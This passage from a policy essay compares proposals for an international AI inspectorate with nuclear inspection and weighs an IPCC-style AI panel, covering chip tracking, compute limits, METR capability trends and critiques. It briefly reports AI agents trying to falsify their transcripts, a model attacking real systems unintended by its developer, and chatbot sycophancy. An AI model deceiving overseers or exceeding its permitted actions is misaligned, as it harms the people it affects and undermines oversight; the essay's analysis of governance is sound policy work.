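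Many of the incidents might not have counted under the state laws anyway, because they do not seem to have caused the serious harm that those laws usually require. OpenAI's agents might fall under the exception for models that deceive their developers, because they tried to falsify their transcripts. Anthropic's four cases probably would not, because the company found no attempt at concealment. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit most of these events better, but not the false tip in Philadelphia, which harmed nobody and breached no system. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because even a harmless failure can reveal a fault before it causes an accident.

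## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

METR and the UN panel could study the Hugging Face breach only as far as OpenAI let them. Nuclear inspectors have much stronger rights. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, measures the material in them and can report a government to the UN Security Council. Many proposals for an AI inspectorate borrow from the IAEA.

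### How the IAEA checks a country

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each signs an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and the agency keeps accounts for each site. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should end the year with 105. If inspectors find only 96, 9 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA assumes that 8 could be enough for a bomb.

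The agency supplements this accounting with remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. If it still needs more information, it can request a special inspection. Its board of governments can refer a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

South Africa is the clearest success of nuclear inspection. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors compared years of records from its enrichment plant with the uranium it declared. After the president disclosed the weapons in 1993, they also examined what was left of the programme and found no sign that the government had withheld anything. South Africa wanted to convince other countries that it had disarmed, which helped the inspectors a great deal.

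In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples and detected that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, but the government refused a special inspection. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that countries with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions.

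The agency had also missed a secret programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Governments can now sign an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that signing is voluntary, so the countries that cause the most concern can refuse.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections. The five include the United States and China, which an AI inspectorate would most need to inspect. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent because each side's inspectors visited the other's sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell the two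 missiles apart by measuring radiation from the warheads, but no instrument can yet distinguish a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

### Four possible institutions

Besides an expert commission like the IPCC and a separate organisation for standards and monitoring, Ho and colleagues describe two other institutions:

- A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that could not afford their own. Access could reward countries for accepting restrictions, but might also spread dangerous technology.
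- An **AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers computing power and access to models. It might struggle to get that access, and could draw safety researchers away from the companies.

Only the standards organisation could become an inspectorate. The mildest version would rely on countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter version would check whether national regulators apply international standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The strictest would inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that governments will find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

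The aviation model looks the most attainable, because international inspectors would mainly examine national regulators and could leave company secrets to those regulators. But it requires national regulators competent enough to certify, and the United States has no permanent agency with authority over frontier models.

### A draft treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a much stricter agreement. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades.

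The proposed treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold for the ban is one hundredth of the one US state laws use to define a frontier model. The ban would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s, which can perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in training, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban.

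| | IAEA | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What governments declare | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Every cluster above the limit, with its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, within 120 days |
| What the accounts cover | Material that enters, leaves and stays at each site | A chip register updated every 90 days, with 14 days' notice of any transfer; broken chips count until the agency certifies their destruction |
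| What inspectors examine | Material, equipment and records | Chips, chip factories, and the code and data for medium-sized training runs |
| Who inspects | The agency's own staff | American and Chinese inspectors, alongside a new technical body |
| Who responds to violations | The Security Council | The member countries, first with diplomacy and sanctions, then by disrupting the project |

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to attend each medium-sized run and approve it in writing. They would also check that the code used only methods from an approved list. The two countries would initially form the treaty's governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This gives both countries a reason to join, but the body could do little against either of them.

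*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, including MIRI's, and finds that they overlap heavily. Seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones.

### How far chips resemble uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits, and many advise against copying any single institution. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows what would not work for AI.

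Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical and hard to make. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory.

Existing chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely find more. But satellites reliably detect only data centres with computing power above that of about 10,000 H100s, while MIRI's treaty would require inspectors to find clusters as small as 17 H100s. To find clusters that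 small, inspectors would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and local police employed by the government under inspection.

A chip count is also a weak measure of danger. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it without owning the chips that trained it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the people who run them, whereas judging an AI system's abilities requires expertise comparable to that of its developers.

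Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, but companies build frontier AI. This makes an international inspectorate more complicated, but need not prevent one. A treaty binds only governments, which would then have to pass laws that bind the companies. The US Congress passed such a law in 1998 to make private firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into chemical plants.

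Under MIRI's draft treaty, a Chinese inspector would have to check an American company's training code. The treaty forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember trade secrets. The treaty's list of approved methods would limit the damage, since the code could contain only methods already on it. An agency with milder rules would not have this protection.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less intrusive check, in which inspectors would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If they later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This could reduce the amount of code inspectors need to read, but it would work only at facilities they know about.

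Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today, which the treaty would ban, would need only 10²² in just over four years and could then be trained without approval. At a sixfold yearly improvement, this would take about two and a half years.

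The agency could lower its limits, but it would then have to find ever smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to fail first. MIRI's treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if governments limited only computing power, progress would continue through data and algorithms.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and interviews would miss research done by AI agents. The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest here. An inspectorate that counts chips could probably delay advances in AI by several years, but it could not enforce a fixed limit on what AI can do.

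### Objections to an inspectorate

Critics worry that a central agency would concentrate too much power. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, observe that a single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and that its failure could discredit better attempts later. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because control of superintelligence might otherwise rest with one to ten people. That argument is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it offers less to Kenya or India, which would have to obey the council without initially having a seat on it.

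Nuclear history suggests that an agreement can also fail because it is unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. MIRI's proposal avoids this problem with China by giving both the United States and China a veto, but it may still be unfair to other countries.

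The second objection is lost innovation. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some of AI's benefits. Existing models could keep running, and the agency could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but better general-purpose models would have to wait. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies this loss. Someone who puts the risk far lower could reasonably disagree. An agency that only certified national regulators would sacrifice much less innovation, since companies could keep training larger models as long as they met the safety standards.

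Enforcement is the hardest problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that such agreements are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break them. But inspections do not have to be perfect. In the game between two developers, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery exceeded one half. Hatz also cites a study concluding that verifying AI treaties might become no harder than verifying nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods in advance and focus on chips.

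The risk of being caught violating a treaty deters a country only if others can still respond. MIRI's proposed treaty would let members escalate from sanctions to disrupting a violator's AI project. This might work against a small country, but it could start a war if used against the United States or China.

A treaty may also come too late. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took 11 years to go from the start of talks to entry into force. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 over those 11 years. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions later, which seems more realistic than waiting for a complete agreement.

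### What governments have agreed so far

The nearest thing to an international inspectorate is a network of national AI safety institutes, which the United States helped launch in November 2024. It began with ten members, including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The institutes test models together and compare methods. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no right to enter a company, and its members may see only what developers choose to share.

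After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The incident channel could still be useful when an AI agent from one country breaks into systems in the other, although each government would decide what to disclose.

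In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit what companies train.

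China has made broader proposals, including a Global AI Governance Action Plan and a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, both in July 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese institutions, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. China's plans emphasise development and cooperation, and do not provide for foreign inspection of Chinese laboratories. The United States rejects UN governance of AI, so the two countries do not agree on where to negotiate.

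*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal for two governments to start talks immediately and set up a first version of an international AI agency by 2028. Neither government announced such talks in September or November.

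## Where the comparison with climate assessment holds and where it fails

A scientific panel is easier to create than an international inspectorate, because governments give up no power when they ask experts to review evidence. This helps explain why so many proposals for governing AI start from the IPCC. The argument behind them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A shared account of the evidence helped governments cooperate on climate change.
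2. AI poses a similar problem that crosses borders.
3. A similar body would therefore help governments cooperate on AI.

### Did shared evidence help governments cooperate?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from 1990, when treaty talks opened within months of the IPCC's first report. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, say the IPCC's evidence made those talks possible. That may be right, but governments were already considering a treaty when they founded the IPCC. The 1988 UN resolution quoted in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025) asked the IPCC to identify elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". The same political interest could have produced both the IPCC and the treaty. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI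 panel's secretariat, so she has a stake in the success of such bodies.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue more cautiously, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, that shared scientific understanding is necessary for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation but does not guarantee cooperation. Fossil-fuel emissions, for example, have grown since 1990 despite shared scientific understanding of climate change.

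Governments can also reject an assessment outright. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts assessed the world's agricultural science. They criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected their reports. Velasco and colleagues attribute the rejection to conflicting economic interests and entrenched policies. An AI panel faces the same risk, since the United States, which has the largest AI industry, has already voted against the UN panel's membership.

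An assessment also needs someone to use its findings. The IPCC's reports went to governments that were negotiating treaties. A UN committee has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 without setting any standards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency and others use its work to set them. The UN's AI panel reports to a yearly two-day Dialogue that cannot bind anyone. The climate and radiation examples therefore support pairing an assessment body with one that negotiates or sets standards, and AI has no strong equivalent of the second body.

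### Is AI a similar problem?

Someone in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third. A developer that delays a risky model also bears the losses itself, while everyone shares the added safety. These similarities to climate change make cooperation desirable, but they do not show that a body like the IPCC would produce it.

In the table, a feature favours the analogy if AI resembles climate in a way the argument depends on. It weakens the analogy if AI differs from climate in a way that would make an IPCC-style body less useful, and reverses it if cooperation should be easier on AI than on climate.

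| Feature | Climate | Frontier AI | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What scientists measure | Gases and temperatures, in standard units | Abilities, safeguards and behaviour, with no common unit | Weakens |
| Who owns the evidence | Mostly universities and public agencies | Mostly the developers | Weakens |
| How settled the theory is | Well-understood physics, with gaps such as ice sheets | No theory that reliably predicts a new model's dangerous abilities | Weakens |
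| How fast the object changes | Over years and decades | Over months | Weakens |
| How many actors matter | Nearly 200 countries and billions of fuel users | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Reverses |
| Whether harm is gradual | Mostly, with possible tipping points | Gradual for jobs, possibly sudden for weapons or cyberattacks | Favours for gradual harms, weakens for sudden ones |
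| How benefits and costs fall | Each country pays for its own cuts, and all benefit | Each developer pays for its own restraint, and all benefit | Favours, though rivalry is stronger |

The most serious difference is probably who owns the evidence. Independent scientists had climate models as good as Exxon's, so the IPCC did not need the company's files. An AI panel cannot build its own frontier model to check what a developer says. Pouget and colleagues warn that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect which data a company chooses to share.

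Measuring the danger would be difficult even with full access. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They explain that most tests compare models under simple, controlled conditions. To estimate a real danger, an assessor needs to know what determined attackers could do with a model and their other tools against defenders who respond, which these test scores don't show.

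A panel can conclude less when the theory is unsettled, but an honest account of the disagreements becomes more valuable. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first and reached consensus only through sustained work.

AI looks more like the ozone problem than climate change because a few companies' decisions have a large effect, as they did with CFCs. Ho and colleagues list the ozone treaty's scientific panel alongside the IPCC as a possible model. But CFC makers could profit from selling substitutes, whereas AI developers have no separate safe product to switch to. Having few developers removes one obstacle to an agreement, but they would still have the same reasons to race.

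The ozone treaty's technology panel looked for substitutes for each use of a chemical. An AI panel could similarly assess whether a working safeguard exists for each dangerous ability, and how soon every developer could use it. Governments could act on these findings more easily than on a general account of risk.

The burdens of restraint follow the same pattern in AI as in climate, but the politics are harder because leading in AI might give a country a military advantage over its rivals, which burning more coal does not. But an AI accident could do great damage to the developer and its home country, which gives both a selfish reason for some caution. Power station operators and their home countries have a weaker selfish reason to limit emissions, because the harm spreads around the world.

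### How quickly an assessment would go out of date

METR tracks AI progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a success rate of about 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The UN panel gives a range of four to seven months. The number of doublings a reader would miss between two reports is the time between them divided by the doubling time.

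| Time between reports | Doublings | What a one-hour limit would become |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 10 to 18 | About 1,250 to 262,000 hours |
| One year | 2 to 3 | About 3 to 8 hours |
| Six months | 1 to 1.5 | About 2 to 3 hours |

At the average rate since 1990, carbon dioxide in the air would rise by only about 3% in six years. An IPCC report can therefore remain a good guide for most of a cycle, while an AI report on the same schedule would describe models no longer in use.

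The calculation extends a past trend, which could slow down or speed up. The six-year figures illustrate how badly a fixed schedule could fail and are not forecasts. At the upper figure, tasks would take one person about 131 working years.

The trend seems more reliable than any single measurement. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but ErnestScribbler did not test for this bias.

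Doublings in time horizon also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. The models found it much easier to move from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The number of doublings since a measurement therefore shows how out of date it is, but is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the models have become.

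Even yearly forecasts can fail within weeks. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would manage tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already manage about 12 hours. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained too few long tasks. Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Publishing more often will therefore keep a panel more up to date, but it won't necessarily make the panel more certain.

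### The case that an IPCC for AI would be a mistake

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects the first premise. In an earlier article for the institute, James Broughel argues that the IPCC is too pessimistic, pushes scientists towards a common view and lets governments fill author teams with people who share their ideology. Jessica Melugin, who directs the institute's technology centre, adds in an article for Fox News that political delegates distort the summaries and that extreme scenarios have skewed policymakers' view of the climate. She expects the same alarmism to damage AI.

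Melugin also doubts that other governments would act in good faith. China is competing with the United States for leadership in AI, and the European Union has repeatedly fined American technology companies, including $5.1 billion for Google in 2018. She sees no reason to give either influence over American firms. Her most basic objection is that no small group can gather all the knowledge spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. She argues that markets handle rapid and unpredictable change better than expert committees do.

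There is some evidence that the IPCC exaggerates. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues which found that IPCC summaries make more extreme claims than the reports they summarize. He calls the result preliminary because the data were not yet available. In response to criticism of its most extreme emissions scenario, the IPCC says that the scenario was one of five illustrations from the scientific literature and that its next assessment will consider newer ones. This reply is fair, but it does not show that readers gave the extreme scenario the right weight. Older projections of average temperature have mostly proved accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IPCC is generally alarmist.

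According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's adviser to the interim International AI Safety Report recorded a similar concern, that the report's tone was "excessively negative". The episode also suggests that an assessment can counter groupthink by printing dissent next to the majority view.

Several of the institute's other objections apply less to AI than to climate. Governments cannot edit the UN panel's reports, so they cannot politicise a summary the way Melugin describes. Letting Chinese or European experts help review research does not give China or Europe power over American companies. A panel could not start approving models unless governments passed laws giving it that power.

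The argument about dispersed knowledge is a good reason not to let a panel plan the development of AI, but a weaker reason not to let one review evidence. Markets depend on reliable information as much as regulators do, and customers cannot reward a company for avoiding a danger that only its own staff know about.

### The opposite complaint

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked that the IPCC compares models built by separate research groups. But they feared that an AI equivalent would understate risk. In their view, the need for consensus exposes the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and its reports have understated the pace of warming relative to the upper range of projections. AI developers and their home governments would have strong commercial and strategic reasons to press for reassuring conclusions.

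Governments do sometimes weaken the text. Fielder Cook (2023) describes how they dropped a high-confidence sentence from an IPCC summary that year, after hours of discussion. The hopeful sentence described fair and feasible policies that countries could expand quickly, but words such as "urgent" proved too sensitive. Fielder Cook argues that the report also played down the risks.

The search for consensus can also cause understatement, as can pressure from governments. Bommasani notes that this search favours expected outcomes, because experts can agree on those more easily, and may play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that published only what all its members accepted could leave out the possibilities that governments most need to consider.

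The institute and the workshop accuse the IPCC of opposite faults, and both can be right about different passages. Climate scientists can test these accusations by comparing old projections with later temperatures. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can test estimates of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Risk models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so they may underestimate the total risk. An AI panel could therefore be badly biased in either direction for years and nobody could prove it, which is a strong reason for it to publish its methods, assumptions and members' disagreements.

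### Who the reports hold responsible

The IPCC states clearly that humans cause global warming. Its chair, Jim Skea, said in December 2025 that the panel must say so in a "very clear way" (Thomet, 2025, *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*). Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the UN's AI panel does the reverse, using wording that hides the people who build and sell the models (Salvaggio, 2026, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*).

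In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as ones that pursue "human-defined objectives" and "are designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, though the EU's AI Act later restored the reference to design. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere". For example, the panel writes that chatbots have developed sycophancy, the habit of flattering users. He replies that companies strengthened this habit in training and released the models anyway, because their business depends on keeping users engaged. He also finds almost nothing in the panel's report about the workers who label training data. He argues that the wording matters because governments without their own AI researchers may copy it into policy. If a law treats deception as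 something a machine does, officials may not ask who chose the training data, the rewards or the release date.

Salvaggio's criticism is useful but overstated. He quotes the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, and the panel's central finding on governance is that developers set their own danger thresholds. Models can also behave in ways that companies did not choose. Anthropic did not intend Mythos 5 to attack real systems, and a report that described only executives' decisions would leave out this technical problem. The panel could easily cover both the decisions and the behaviour by writing that a company trained and released a model that deceives its testers.

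The IPCC is also a less helpful template here than Salvaggio suggests. Its phrase "human activities" covers subsistence farmers as well as oil companies, and in 2014 governments removed figures from an IPCC summary that compared groups of countries. An AI panel that named the responsible companies would go further than the IPCC's summaries usually do. The UN's AI panel is freer to do this because no government has to approve its text.

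### Proposed adaptations

**A scientific conference as convenor.** Bommasani distinguishes three tasks: producing evidence, reviewing it and forming a consensus about it. He thinks that the International AI Safety Report reviews evidence well, but that nobody is forming a consensus. He proposes giving that task to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. It could set up a permanent working group, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and survey researchers before and after public debates.

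Bommasani would begin with narrow questions, such as which safety tests researchers trust and whether computing power is a good legal threshold. This would help regulators, since the EU requires "state of the art" evaluations without saying exactly which tests qualify. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and that many attendees work for AI companies, but he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. The conference might well produce a respected list of tests, but it would be a poor place to settle how much risk is acceptable, because it represents researchers and not the public.

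Pouget and colleagues proposed two assessments. The UN would publish a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would publish a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments now have two yearly reports by independent experts and none that they approve together. This gives them more current evidence than the proposed UN report would have, but less political commitment.

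Yearly reports may still be too slow for some subjects. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups report every six months, which would keep the gap to about one doubling. The workshop's participants preferred updates prompted by events such as a much stronger model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is an early example. Rapid briefs get less review, so they suit new incidents better than slow-moving questions such as AI's effect on employment.

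Suleyman hoped that a trusted panel would encourage companies to share information even before any law required it. That might increase disclosure, but it would not guarantee access to company data, and a company could still withhold its worst results. One proposal from the workshop was to give the public general findings and trusted technical bodies the sensitive details. Another was to have a neutral body collect reports, as NASA does for aviation. NASA's system began because companies hesitated to share safety data with regulators.

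Companies may also fear lawsuits if they disclose a danger before they have fixed it. Participants therefore proposed a safe harbour, or legal protection for those who report in good faith. It should protect the act of reporting but not the conduct reported, or a company could escape responsibility for negligence by reporting it. None of these measures guarantees access unless a law requires disclosure. Legislators could build on the summaries of in-house risks that three US states already require, and let officials share them with a panel under confidentiality rules.

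AI tools that speed up research reviews would help climate scientists too. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie) describes how the exponential growth of research makes it harder to assess. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 13 climate scientists used a tool built on Google's Gemini to assess the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents, on which the evidence conflicts.

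The tool drafted an outline and then a full report, which the scientists revised section by section. They produced a synthesis of 79 papers in about 46 hours of combined working time, and estimated that such work normally takes 100 to 200 hours. They kept most of the tool's text but wrote 58% of the final version themselves. The tool's output sometimes included false details or missed caveats, and the tool sometimes changed its answers when users pushed back. The time saved is also uncertain, because the experiment had no comparison group and the scientists who estimated it also co-wrote the study.

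An AI panel would have an additional problem, since it might use a company's model to review evidence about that company's models. It could compare tools from several developers and have people check the original sources, but that would use up some of the time the tools saved.

Software also cannot agree to anything on a government's behalf. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the IPCC's value lies partly in the discussions through which researchers and governments reach a common position. They warn that interest groups could use AI to produce rival "shadow" reports from the same research. If anyone can quickly generate a plausible assessment, governments will need reasons beyond plausibility to trust the official one, such as open records of who wrote it and how they answered critics.
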